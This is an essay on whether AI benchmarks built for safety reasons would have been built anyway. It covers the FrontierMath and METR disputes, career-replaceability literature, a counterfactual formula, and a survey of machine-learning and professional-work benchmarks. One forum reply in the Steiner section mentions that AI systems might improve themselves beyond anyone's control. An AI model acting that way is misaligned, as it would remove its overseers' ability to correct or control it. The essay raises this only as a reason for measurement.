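# Would someone else have built the benchmark? Replaceability arguments in AI evaluation

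## The claim that someone else would have built the benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, and the score is usually the share that a system gets right. Many people build benchmarks just to find out which system is better. Others build them mainly to reduce risks from AI, because they think advanced systems could cause a catastrophe and want governments and the public to see how fast the systems are improving.

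Critics, who often share that fear, object that a benchmark also gives AI developers a target. A common reply is that someone else would have built much the same benchmark anyway, so the safety-motivated builder has changed little except what the public knows. This reply depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not.

### Measurement and target

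David Rein works at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for abilities that could make them dangerous. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), he describes what usually happens to a benchmark. Models do very poorly on it when it is new. Scores rise as developers improve their models, until the benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that it can no longer be used to tell them apart.

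Over that life, a benchmark is both a measurement that helps answer a question about the world and a target that gives developers a number to raise. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) ties the research institute's benchmarks to questions about AI's economic impact and what drives its capabilities. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as turning performance into "an explicit optimization target", which developers can then often reach through sustained effort.

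Most criticism of targets is about Goodhart's law. When people optimise for a measure, it stops being a good one because they find ways to raise the number without improving what it stands for. People worried about AI risk fear instead that the target will work and the system will become more capable. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* conjectures that AI systems' inability to keep learning over long stretches of work may persist partly because no strong benchmark tests for it. If so, whoever supplies the benchmark helps to remove the limitation. When safety work has the side effect of making AI systems more capable, or making them so sooner, this is called a capabilities externality.

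In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked whether such work does more good than harm in expectation. Michael Dickens replied that the biggest downside by far was faster AI development, which benchmarks could cause by helping companies learn how to build more powerful systems and by making progress more visible, thereby attracting investment.

How much a benchmark helps a company depends on the company's access to it. A developer tries many changes on small experimental models and keeps the ones that raise the score. A benchmark the developer can run at will guides each of those choices, whereas a single outside test measures only the finished model. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raised this concern. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, commissioned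 and owns 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. Those 50 form a held-out set, hidden from developers to provide an independent check on scores. Critics on AI safety forums accused Epoch AI of giving a company an unusually valuable target. A defender answered that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself with little delay. One critic largely accepted this, assuming the same mathematicians would have been as willing to work for OpenAI directly.

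A benchmark can influence investment even if no developer trains on it. METR's best-known result is a chart of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a post by someone who built one of METR's tasks and is now "less proud" of it, notes that the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the chart as the exponential curve to bet on. The post compares the chart to Moore's law, the forecast of steady progress in computer chips that chip companies came to treat as a schedule. Its evidence that the chart affected funding is thin, resting on Sequoia's fame and investors' habit of following one another. A commenter also objected that METR released the chart in March 2025, too late to have influenced the models that first established the trend.

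Benchmarks labeled as safety benchmarks can have the same problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used ordinary benchmarks to give each of 26 chat models a general capabilities score, then measured how closely it correlated with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests whether a model's answers suit human preferences and which researchers have used as a test of alignment. The paper counts anything under 40% as low. A developer can therefore score higher on some safety benchmarks just by making a more capable model.

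However, few benchmarks attract this much attention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025, and 63.2% of them were used by only one developer. The worry about targets applies mainly to the few that several companies report and compete over.

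### Who builds benchmarks

Four kinds of builder matter to the argument. AI companies write tests for their own models and publish some of them. Academics publish benchmarks as research. Commercial evaluators sell testing, rankings or graded tasks to AI companies and their customers. Safety-motivated organisations, such as METR and the Center for AI Safety, build benchmarks mainly to reduce risks from AI. Epoch AI is a borderline case in this last group. Its stated mission is public understanding of AI, but both its critics and defenders in the FrontierMath dispute judged it by its effect on risk.

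Other people can certainly build benchmarks. ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs its own benchmarks, advised the US government in *Benchmarks Matter* to draw on expertise that research labs, independent organisations, academia and open-source communities already have. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the benchmark authors in their catalogue worked in industry, 39.0% in academia and 10.1% at non-profits. These categories do not match the four kinds of builder, because "industry" combines AI companies with commercial evaluators, and the non-profits include the Allen Institute for AI, which develops models itself. Still, safety-motivated organisations can account for only a small part of the supply of benchmarks that companies choose to advertise.

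### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the reply runs as follows.

1. Others would build something similar. If the safety-motivated builder stayed out, an AI company, an academic group or a commercial evaluator would test for the same ability.
2. AI companies already have targets of their own. They run internal evaluations, tests of their own models whose tasks they do not publish, and these tell them where to improve.
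3. The substitute, meaning the benchmark or evaluation that would exist if the one in question did not, would be about as good, as prominent and as early.
4. The substitute would tell the public less.
5. So the safety-motivated builder mainly adds transparency.

Premise 5 is the conclusion, and the other four support it in different ways. Premise 1 supports it only in combination with premise 3, because a substitute that arrived two years late, or that no company cared about doing well on, would not have sped up AI as much. Premise 2 could support the conclusion without either. If internal evaluations already steer a company's research, an outsider's benchmark adds little to that research, even if nobody else would have built it.

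Premise 4 keeps the argument from proving too much. If the substitute had matched the original in every respect, it would also have given the public the same knowledge, so the safety-motivated builder would have made no difference, good or bad.

This makes premises 3 and 4 somewhat harder to defend together, because the substitute has to be as useful to developers as the original but less useful to everyone else. An academic benchmark might match the original in quality and prominence, but academics publish, so the public would learn much the same from it. The public would learn nothing from a company's internal evaluation, but that evaluation could not be as prominent, since rival companies cannot compete over a test they have never seen. A forum critic of METR's time horizon made this second point while conceding premise 2, arguing that AI companies can and do run similar tests internally,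 but a public metric lets them compare themselves with one another. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to say which substitute they have in mind and assume the same one in all five premises.

### Steiner's question

The shortest statements of several of these premises come from a forum exchange. Charlie Steiner began it by asking why anyone regards capabilities benchmarks as safety work. Steiner did not find it very useful to know how well models perform machine learning tasks, and was unsure whether legislators would. But someone building an AI to do machine learning research would clearly value a benchmark that showed where to improve.

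One answer was that rules slowing or restricting AI need thresholds, which benchmark results can provide. Policymakers who doubt that AI will matter much may more readily accept a rule that takes effect only if a future model reaches a certain score. People who predicted the score correctly would also earn a track record. The participants disagreed about how well this would work. One proposed asking political staff which hypothetical result would change their minds. Another doubted that staff could predict this about themselves, and thought that many evaluations were really meant to persuade people in the technology industry.

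Another participant supplied both premise 2 and premise 4, suggesting that AI companies already have internal benchmarks of all kinds and need no outside help, but the public does not learn how their models score. An open benchmark would then let society follow the progress without giving the companies a significant advantage. The participant qualified this with "perhaps", as a guess at what benchmark builders were thinking, and gave no evidence about what the companies' internal tests contain. Baack and colleagues support a weaker claim, that companies probably use more benchmarks than they advertise. But a company can have many private tests and still lack a good one for a particular ability.

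Another reply was that capabilities "are not bottlenecked on benchmarks", so one more is extremely unlikely to make a significant difference to progress. This could be true because companies have good internal tests or because there are already plenty of public ones. It would make premise 1 unnecessary, since a benchmark that developers do not need does no harm even if it has no substitute. Critics of the FrontierMath arrangement believed the opposite about the hardest tests. One said that difficult benchmarks of really high quality are much scarcer than training data and more important for progress. Both claims could be true, since an ordinary coding test might add almost nothing to progress while an exceptional set of research problems might add a good deal.

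In the same reply, the writer gave reasons to measure AI's skill at AI research in particular. Companies that automate their research may advance faster, the techniques behind leading models may spread, and in the extreme case AI systems might improve themselves beyond anyone's control. Governments would want warning of these developments. Still, the writer doubted that building capabilities benchmarks was the most effective way to work on safety.

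Steiner's side of the exchange was less puzzled by tests for help with biological weapons, because companies have commercial reasons to make their products safer in that respect. It was more puzzled by benchmarks of machine learning, software engineering and research, where companies want to sell or use the same abilities that worry safety researchers. One participant who defended such benchmarks as a way of persuading sceptics admitted that they would persuade sceptical funders too. Another suggested that a benchmark might be good for evaluating an ability but of limited use for training it, if its tasks covered only a small part of the field. That defence has nothing to do with replaceability, and it does not answer the worry about investment.

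### A different defence

Some defenders of benchmarks accept that benchmarks speed up AI but say that the benefits are larger. During the FrontierMath dispute, one participant's best guess was that informing the world did more good than the acceleration did harm. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center first housed the team that became METR, has defended sharing information about AI capabilities on the same ground, with rough estimates of the benefits and the harms. A reply to Steiner linked to a survey by the funder Open Philanthropy on the acceleration risks of its own grant programmes.

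This cost-benefit defence doesn't depend on whether someone else would have built the benchmark. A person can believe that nobody else would have built FrontierMath for years and that it helped OpenAI, but that it was still worth building because of what the world learned. Evidence that substitutes are late or poor would undermine the replaceability argument but not this defence, provided the benefits are large enough.

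One can also accept replaceability and reject benchmark building. One forum critic granted that "someone else is going to make a benchmark" and concluded that safety researchers should let them, and work instead on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. On this view, the builder does little harm but also little good. Dickens gave a reason to think the good is small. In his judgement, people with power over AI development have ignored alarming results and let companies release the models anyway. If he is right, the transparency would be worth very little even if premise 5 were entirely true.

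People often mix the two defences. A METR staff member answered criticism of the time horizon chart by writing that companies already believe in and aim for AI that improves itself, while the public does not, so METR tells the public what the companies already think. This argument repeats premises 2 and 4. The staff member also conceded that the chart had probably created some hype, but judged the project highly positive overall. That is a cost-benefit claim, and it needs evidence about what the public and policymakers did with the information.

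## How to work out what one builder changes

The idea that someone else would have done the same thing comes from career advice. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, wanted to know how much good a person does by taking a worthwhile job that others have also applied for. Their answers changed over time, for reasons that also apply to benchmarks.

### The surgeon

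In the standard example, *Replaceability* (jefftk, 2012) estimates that a surgeon performs about 4,000 life-saving operations in a career. If she retires at 47, about halfway through, her colleagues work somewhat more until the hospital hires someone, and other surgeons save the remaining 2,000 patients. Her impact from becoming a surgeon is therefore the difference between the number of people she saves and the number her replacement would have saved. If she saves 4,400 people and her replacement would have saved 4,000, her choice of career saves 400 additional lives. If she saves only 3,600, 400 more people die than if her replacement had done the job.

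In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) applied the same reasoning to harm. If a graduate called Sophie turns down an engineering job at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it, so by taking it she makes the climate worse only to the extent that the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement. People who say that someone else would have built their benchmark reason about harm in the same way.

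### What 80,000 Hours took back

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started, but retreated from it in 2015 in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd still thought the argument showed that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks. But the argument doesn't show how much smaller, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." Todd apologised for the organisation's early simplifications. It had sometimes suggested that a job's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend taking harmful jobs.

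One reason for the retreat was that an employer who loses a candidate may not find anyone else at the same salary, leaving the work undone. This is probably a bigger problem for benchmarks than for jobs. EA Forum's *Replaceability* extends the idea from careers to donations, where the question is whether another donor would have filled a charity's funding gap. A benchmark resembles the funding gap more than the job, because a hospital that is short of a surgeon advertises the post, while a missing benchmark may go unnoticed.

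Todd also pointed out that the person who gets a job is usually the best candidate, and may be much better than the runner-up. Likewise, a builder with unusual access to experts, or the money to pay them, may make a benchmark that others can't match. Someone who tells funders that a benchmark will be far better than its rivals can't consistently tell critics that someone else would soon have built one just as good.

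Finally, the runner-up goes to work somewhere else. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* (Kirsten, 2021) traces this effect through several charities. The software developer who loses the job at one charity takes a job at another, displacing a weaker developer, who moves to a third. Similarly, if an academic group abandons its benchmark because a safety organisation got there first, it may build a different one instead. The world then has two benchmarks rather than one, and the safety organisation is responsible for some of the second one's effect. This side effect is good if the displaced group consists of safety researchers who turn to alignment, but a group that works for an AI company may go back to improving models.

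80,000 Hours concluded that people should either look closely at their own case or rely on other considerations. It suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. A benchmark builder can similarly ask the groups most likely to build a substitute whether they plan to, although a company may not answer. 80,000 Hours also raised moral objections to the replaceability argument, but these don't affect the estimate of what one builder changes.

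### When nobody is displaced

Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* disputed the assumption that each new employee takes someone else's place. Some firms hire everyone who is good enough. Kuhn's example was the trading firm Jane Street, which was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody else's job, so the firm has one more employee than it would have had otherwise.

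Most employers fall somewhere in between. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan used supply and demand to estimate how many jobs one more entrant adds to a field. An extra willing worker slightly lowers wages, which leads employers to hire more people and some other workers to leave. The expected number of extra jobs is e_d / (e_s + e_d), where e_d is how strongly hiring responds to wages and e_s is how strongly the supply of workers does. This ranges from close to 0 where a regulator fixes the number of places, as in British medical training, to close to 1 for the kind of employer that Kuhn described. If both sides respond equally, it is 0.5. Todd, commenting on Kuhn's post, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8.

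Benchmark builders compete more for grants, publication and developers' attention than for wages, but the same range applies. A funder with money for only one test of an ability resembles a medical school with a fixed number of places, because funding one team means rejecting another. A funder that backs every good proposal resembles Jane Street. There, a new benchmark adds to the total without displacing another, so "someone else would have built it" is false even though many other people are building benchmarks.

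Paul Christiano replied to Kuhn that a hiring threshold isn't fixed. As more people enter finance, firms should slowly raise their standards, which offsets part of each new arrival's effect. The same could happen with benchmarks. A reviewer who has seen twenty coding benchmarks will probably expect more of the next one, so a new benchmark can crowd out a fraction of another even if nobody is visibly turned away.

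### Three meanings of "it would exist anyway"

People who say that a benchmark would exist anyway may have any of three situations in mind, and each calls for a different calculation.

Displacement happens when building one benchmark prevents another from being built. An academic group might drop its half-finished test of AI research skills when a safety organisation releases one. As with the surgeon, the right comparison is between the benchmark and the one it displaced.

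Often, though, people build many benchmarks regardless of what any one builder does. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), the track received 987 submissions in 2023 and 1,820 in 2024, when it accepted 25.3%, or about 460 papers. Funders also support many benchmarks at once. Open Philanthropy gave $25 million through a call for benchmarks of AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. It had expected to give each project between $0.3 million and $3 million, so the money would cover at least eight projects and perhaps dozens.

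The builder needs to know the effect of one more benchmark, which can be very different from the average effect. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, showed how large the difference can be in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*. Dividing the benefits of British medicine by the number of doctors gives about 70 lives per career. But when a doctor leaves, the others take over that doctor's most important work and drop their own least important work. Lewis fitted a curve to data from different countries and estimated that going from 300 to 301 doctors per 100,000 people saves about seven lives over the extra doctor's career. Lewis's final guess, which also allowed for wealth, the work of nurses and other staff, and the fixed number of medical school places, was one or two lives.

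A developer that already has twenty coding benchmarks probably learns little from another. An ability that companies can sell may attract both benchmark builders and heavy investment, in which case its rapid progress would not be evidence that the benchmarks caused it. Similarly, rich countries have more doctors, but they also have better health for other reasons.

However, benchmarks differ in influence far more than doctors do. Most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues catalogued were each used by only one developer, while a few became targets for several companies. The typical extra benchmark may therefore have almost no effect, though an exceptional one may have a large effect. Some abilities can also be poorly covered even when the total number of benchmarks is large. When Open Philanthropy opened its call, it found almost no benchmarks that measured progress towards agents capable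 of replacing professionals, causing large-scale destruction or greatly speeding up research.

Redundancy is a different case, in which an AI company already has an internal evaluation that steers its research as well as the public benchmark would. A participant in the forum exchange that Steiner began suggested this. The internal evaluation continues whether or not the public benchmark appears, so there is no need to ask how likely a substitute is or how late it would arrive.

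### A formula for displacement

A simple model of displacement can show how much of a benchmark's effect remains after accounting for the substitute. Suppose a benchmark is useful to developers for L months and speeds up AI development by a in each month. The best unit for a is time, such as how many days sooner AI systems reach a given level. Without a substitute, the benchmark brings progress forward by aL in total.

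Now suppose that if the builder had stayed out, a substitute would have appeared with probability p, after a delay of d months. Its strength relative to the original is q, so that q = 1 means it would have sped up development just as much per month. Within the original's L months, the substitute would have been available for L − d. It would therefore have produced an expected acceleration of apq(L − d) without the builder's help. The acceleration that the builder adds within those months is the difference:

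a[L − pq(L − d)]

If d is longer than L, the substitute arrives too late to count and the full aL remains.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a benchmark is useful for 12 months (L = 12), and there is an 80% chance (p = 0.8) of a substitute that is 70% as strong (q = 0.7) and arrives four months late (d = 4). The substitute offsets 0.8 × 0.7 × (12 − 4), or about 4.5 months' worth of acceleration. The builder is still responsible for about 7.5 of the original 12 months' effect, even though someone else would very probably have built something similar.

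The result is very different if a substitute is almost certain (p = 0.95), equally strong (q = 1) and only a month late (d = 1). About 1.6 months' worth of the effect then remains. In this case the reply to critics looks good, because close to 90% of the acceleration would have happened anyway.

A result like this requires all three assumptions to be favourable, because the formula multiplies them. If the substitute is 90% likely, 90% as strong and one month late, about a quarter of the effect still remains. In the less favourable example, even if the substitute were certain to appear, the remainder would only fall from 7.5 months to 6.4. A builder who is confident that somebody would have made a similar benchmark therefore still has to estimate how strong it would have been and how late.

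The delay is easy to misjudge because an idea can exist for some time before developers use it. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, is an example. Christiano, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), noted that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a forum post critical of Christiano's views, said the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of users. Both accounts could be right. For benchmarks, d should run until the substitute starts to influence developers, which may be long after its publication.

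The same post objected to the claim that work matters little if others would do it shortly afterwards. It argued that progress compounds, so a small early gain can have a much larger effect later. A commenter replied that under steady exponential growth, the gain only brings later progress forward by the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain. This is why it helps to measure a in days instead of benchmark points. The reply depends on exponential growth, though, and another participant suggested that the objection might hold under a different pattern of growth.

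The value of q can also be greater than 1. The surgeon who saves 3,600 people does worse than her replacement, and a safety-motivated builder could likewise produce a weaker target than the one it displaces. With p = 0.8, q = 2 and d = 4, the result is slightly negative, so the builder has slowed development. But this happens only if the stronger benchmark is abandoned, and its makers could easily decide that a weak rival is no reason to stop.

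### Counting the substitute's whole life

The formula stops counting at the end of the original's useful life. A substitute that arrived four months late might still be useful four months after the original would have stopped being so. If it too lasts L months, its expected contribution is apqL, and the acceleration that the builder adds over both lifetimes is:

aL(1 − pq)

The delay no longer enters the calculation. In the less favourable example, the remaining effect falls from 7.5 months' worth to about 5.3. In the example with the nearly certain and equal substitute, it falls from about 1.6 to 0.6.

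Suppose an equally strong substitute is certain to appear a month after the original. Building the original puts development ahead by one month's worth of acceleration, and that lead lasts until the original stops being useful. Without the original, the substitute would have kept speeding up development for a month after that point, so by the end of that month development would have reached the same place either way. The builder has therefore caused only a temporary lead. A temporary lead can still do harm if, for example, a company releases a dangerous system before regulators are ready for it.

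The right total depends on what makes a benchmark stop being useful. If general progress in AI will make the tasks too easy by a certain date, a late substitute has less time to be useful and the original formula is correct. If the tasks stay useful until developers have worked on them for a year, the whole-life version is better. Real benchmarks probably fall between these two cases.

In a related estimate, Christiano guessed that if improving AI agents speeds up AI by one day now, about half a day of that gain is lost later, because the easy improvements will already have been made when investment grows. The estimate is very rough, as Christiano was sympathetic to figures from 0 to 0.9 days. It also can't simply be applied on top of the formula. Some of that loss occurs because other people no longer need to make the same improvement, and the formula has already counted this if they would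 have made it by building the substitute.

### The same discount applies to transparency

Replaceability reduces the credit a builder can claim as well as the blame. If the hospital would otherwise have hired another good surgeon, the surgeon it did hire can't take credit for every life she saves. Likewise, a builder can't take full credit for what the public learns from a benchmark that someone else would have built.

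Suppose a benchmark adds an amount b to public knowledge in each month that it is useful. Let s be how much the substitute would tell the public relative to the original, so that s = 1 means just as much and s = 0 means nothing. The same reasoning as before gives the knowledge that the builder adds:

b[L − ps(L − d)]

Apart from b, this formula differs from the one for acceleration only in using s instead of q. The table gives the results for both examples, again with illustrative numbers.

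| Substitute (original useful for 12 months) | Acceleration remaining | Transparency remaining if the substitute is public (s = 1) | Transparency remaining if it is private (s = 0) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% likely, 70% as strong, 4 months late | 7.5 months' worth | 5.6 months' worth | 12 months' worth |
| 95% likely, equally strong, 1 month late | 1.6 months' worth | 1.6 months' worth | 12 months' worth |

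A public substitute that matches the original in every way reduces harm and benefit by the same proportion, so it can't turn a harmful project into a good one. Suppose that before counting any substitute, a benchmark does 12 units of harm by speeding up AI and 8 units of good by informing the public. With the nearly certain public substitute, about 1.6 units of harm and 1 unit of good remain, so the project is still harmful, though less so. If the substitute is equally strong but private, 1.6 units of harm and all 8 units of good remain. The project is then worthwhile, because the substitute would probably have done most of the harm anyway without informing the public.

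The argument for building benchmarks therefore depends on q being larger than s, but q can also be smaller. In the less favourable example, the public substitute is 70% as strong a target but gives the public just as much information. After accounting for replaceability, a larger share of the acceleration remains than of the transparency, so the project offers less transparency relative to the acceleration it causes.

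Christiano guessed that sharing information about AI capabilities does 5 to 10 times as much good as harm. For people who already believe that the benefits exceed the harms, a good public substitute is mainly a reason to do something else. 80,000 Hours came to worry about this use of the argument as well, fearing that it had discouraged some people too much from taking jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own.

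An internal evaluation seems to offer the asymmetry that benchmark builders need, since the company keeps the tasks to itself, but its q may be lower than its technical quality suggests. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of a public benchmark's acceleration comes from showing developers where to improve and half from competition and investment. An equally good internal evaluation replaces the first half but not the second, so q is 0.5. Even if every company already has such an evaluation, so that p = 1 and d = 0, half of the acceleration is still due to whoever built the public benchmark.

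## Whether academics, AI companies or commercial evaluators would build something similar

We can't observe what would have replaced a benchmark if it had never been built. The next best evidence comes from cases in which several kinds of builder tested the same ability, because the release dates show who else was working on it and how far apart their benchmarks came out. The two abilities tested this way are machine learning research and paid professional work. The second matters to anyone forecasting AI's effect on the economy.

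### Two abilities, nine benchmarks

Stanford researchers released *MLAgentBench* in October 2023. It gave an AI agent simple working solutions to 13 machine learning problems and counted how often the agent improved on them by at least 10%. A year later, OpenAI released *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024), a larger test that ranked agents against the human entrants in 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive models. *DSBench* (2024), which also draws on Kaggle, had appeared a month earlier. METR's *RE-Bench* followed in November 2024, with seven open-ended research engineering tasks that 61 human experts also attempted. In April 2025, OpenAI released *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), a harder test that asked agents to reproduce the findings of 20 recent research papers from scratch.

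The earliest of these benchmarks for professional work came from academics. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company in which agents use internal websites and message artificial colleagues. In September 2025, Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help AI developers train and test models, introduced APEX. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors wrote the benchmark's cases based on their daily work, along with the criteria for marking them.

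OpenAI announced *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in the same month. Experienced professionals set tasks from their own jobs, and other experts compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which assesses whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version of a project in place of the finished one bought from a freelancer. In January 2026, Mercor released another benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), with longer tasks that require agents to work across several applications.

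The gap in each row of the table is the number of months since the previous benchmark of the same ability.

| Benchmark | Builder and funding | Release | Gap | Size | Human comparison | What the builder released |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| **Machine learning research** | | | | | | |
| MLAgentBench | Stanford University | Oct 2023 | – | 13 tasks | None; agents improve a starting solution | Tasks and code |
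| MLE-bench | OpenAI, in-house | Oct 2024 | 12 | 75 competitions | Kaggle's past entrants | Code |
| RE-Bench | METR, funded by donations | Nov 2024 | 1 | 7 tasks | 61 experts, eight hours per attempt | Tasks and code |
| PaperBench | OpenAI, in-house | Apr 2025 | 5 | 20 papers, 8,316 graded items | 8 people with or studying for PhDs, on 4 papers | Code; a further held-out set stays internal |
| **Paid professional work** | | | | | | |
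| TheAgentCompany | Carnegie Mellon and others, with an Open Philanthropy grant | Dec 2024 | – | 175 tasks | None | Everything |
| APEX | Mercor, in-house | Sept 2025 | 9 | 200 cases, later 400 | None; experts write the marking criteria | 100 separate example cases |
| GDPval | OpenAI, in-house | Sept 2025 | 0 | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | Blind comparison with professionals' work | 220 tasks |
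| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Oct 2025 | 1 | 240 projects | The freelancers' original work | 10 projects and the grading platform |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor, in-house | Jan 2026 | 3 | 480 tasks | None; experts write the marking criteria | Everything |

### What the short gaps show

Both safety organisations released their benchmarks around the same time as other groups released similar ones. MLE-bench came out a month before METR's RE-Bench, and PaperBench, which came out five months after RE-Bench, would probably still have been released if METR had never built its benchmark. If the Center for AI Safety had not built its own, developers would still have had APEX and GDPval, both released a month earlier.

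The table also leaves out several competing benchmarks. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes SUPER and CSR-Bench, which test whether an agent can get someone else's code running. *FML-bench* (2025) adds eight research tasks. About a dozen benchmarks of machine learning work came out between October 2023 and October 2025, counting these and the related tests cited in these two papers and OpenAI's.

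This is good evidence that other people would have tested the same broad ability. But none of the builders in the table held back because another was building a benchmark, so no benchmark displaced another. RE-Bench added to the benchmarks that existed anyway, and the existence of rivals doesn't prove that one more had little effect.

Release dates could also mislead if the later builders had copied the earlier ones. According to *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), two later benchmarks, MLE-Dojo and MLE-Smith, built on MLE-bench. They aren't evidence that someone else would have built MLE-bench, because they might not exist without it. Copying is a less likely explanation for the one-month gaps. TheAgentCompany took 20 people more than two months to build. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues had to recruit 358 freelancers, then check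 and clean their projects, so the work must have been well under way when OpenAI announced GDPval.

Builders may instead have been responding to the same event, such as the release of a much better model. This would strengthen the argument for replaceability, since the event would still have happened if one of them had not built a benchmark. The MLE-bench and PaperBench papers, both from OpenAI, say that their benchmarks could serve the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which require tests of whether models can do AI research. Those policies gave several organisations a reason to build such tests at around the same time.

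However, the nine benchmarks came from fewer than nine independent decisions. Eight of PaperBench's 13 authors had also worked on MLE-bench, and one of them, Tejal Patwardhan, went on to lead GDPval. If OpenAI had decided not to publish benchmarks, three of the nine would not have been published. TheAgentCompany is a poor example of what academics would build without safety funding, because Open Philanthropy funded it partly out of concern about AI risk.

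### Multiple discovery

Different people often make the same discovery or invention independently at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes likely once the knowledge it builds on exists and society has a use for it.

The benchmarks fit this account fairly well. MLE-bench and DSBench both started from Kaggle's archive of competitions, and their datasets partly overlap. Xu et al. and Patwardhan et al. both used a US government database of jobs to choose occupations, looking for work that is done on computers and accounts for a large total of wages. Once AI agents could use a browser and write code, anyone who wanted to test them on real work could find the same sources.

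Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that even a discovery with only one known discoverer would usually have been made by someone else. Scientists often abandon their work when they learn that someone has already published the result, so only one discoverer is recorded. A published benchmark could displace similar projects in the same way, so a benchmark without a rival may be one that several other teams were planning to build.

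Merton's claim is hard to test, because abandoned projects leave few traces. A list of multiple discoveries also isn't evidence of how common they are, since it leaves out everything that only one person found. The analogy with benchmarks is weakened further because two teams that set out to measure professional work can build very different tests, whereas Newton and Leibniz were both bound to arrive at something recognisable as calculus.

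### How similar is similar enough?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out a month apart and gave nearly opposite impressions of the same generation of models. On GDPval's public tasks, experts judged the best model's work as good as a professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a standard a client would accept.

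Both results can be right because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks take a professional seven hours on average and come with precise instructions. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects average almost 29 hours and include animation, architecture and game development. Mazeika and colleagues call GDPval the work most similar to their own, but say that it can't measure whether AI can automate a whole project. In 2025, someone who had seen only GDPval might have expected AI to replace professionals much sooner than someone who had seen only the Remote Labor Index.

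The machine learning benchmarks differ in similar ways. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle competitions have clear problem statements, clean data and a definite measure of success, whereas in real AI research, working out the problem may be a large part of the work. Starace and colleagues describe many of the competitions as dated and relatively simple. Each RE-Bench task is more open-ended than a competition but narrower than reproducing a whole paper.

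How likely a substitute is depends on how narrowly one defines the benchmark. Someone would almost certainly have tested AI agents on paid work by the end of 2025, but it is much less certain that anyone other than the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI would have tested them on complete freelance projects and published such a low score.

### How many benchmarks each sector builds

Academics help write most papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of such papers, classified 230 as academic, 186 as joint work between academia and industry, and 33 as industry alone, so academics contributed to more than nine in ten. Among the benchmarks that companies advertise in model announcements, as catalogued by Baack and colleagues, industry authors slightly outnumbered academic ones. The first source counts papers and the second counts authors, so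 the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a benchmark from industry is more likely to appear in an announcement.

Many benchmarks exist, but far fewer get regular attention. On 4 June 2026, the collection behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026) held 635 benchmarks and 101,955 reported results. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) used two public indices, one from the testing company Artificial Analysis and one from Epoch AI, to represent what the industry follows most closely, and found 106 benchmarks in them.

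*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked which benchmarks in its sample appeared in 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Eight releases reported MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, or its harder successor. Only one, xAI's Grok 4.1, reported WMDP, which the Center for AI Safety helped build as a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

In the same sample of releases, BBQ has long gone without a serious rival. Academics released it in 2021 to check whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information to answer. More than four years later, every release in the sample that measured bias used BBQ, either alone or with one other test. Other researchers have built bias tests, but companies have mostly not adopted them, which shows that a substitute can exist for years without replacing the original.

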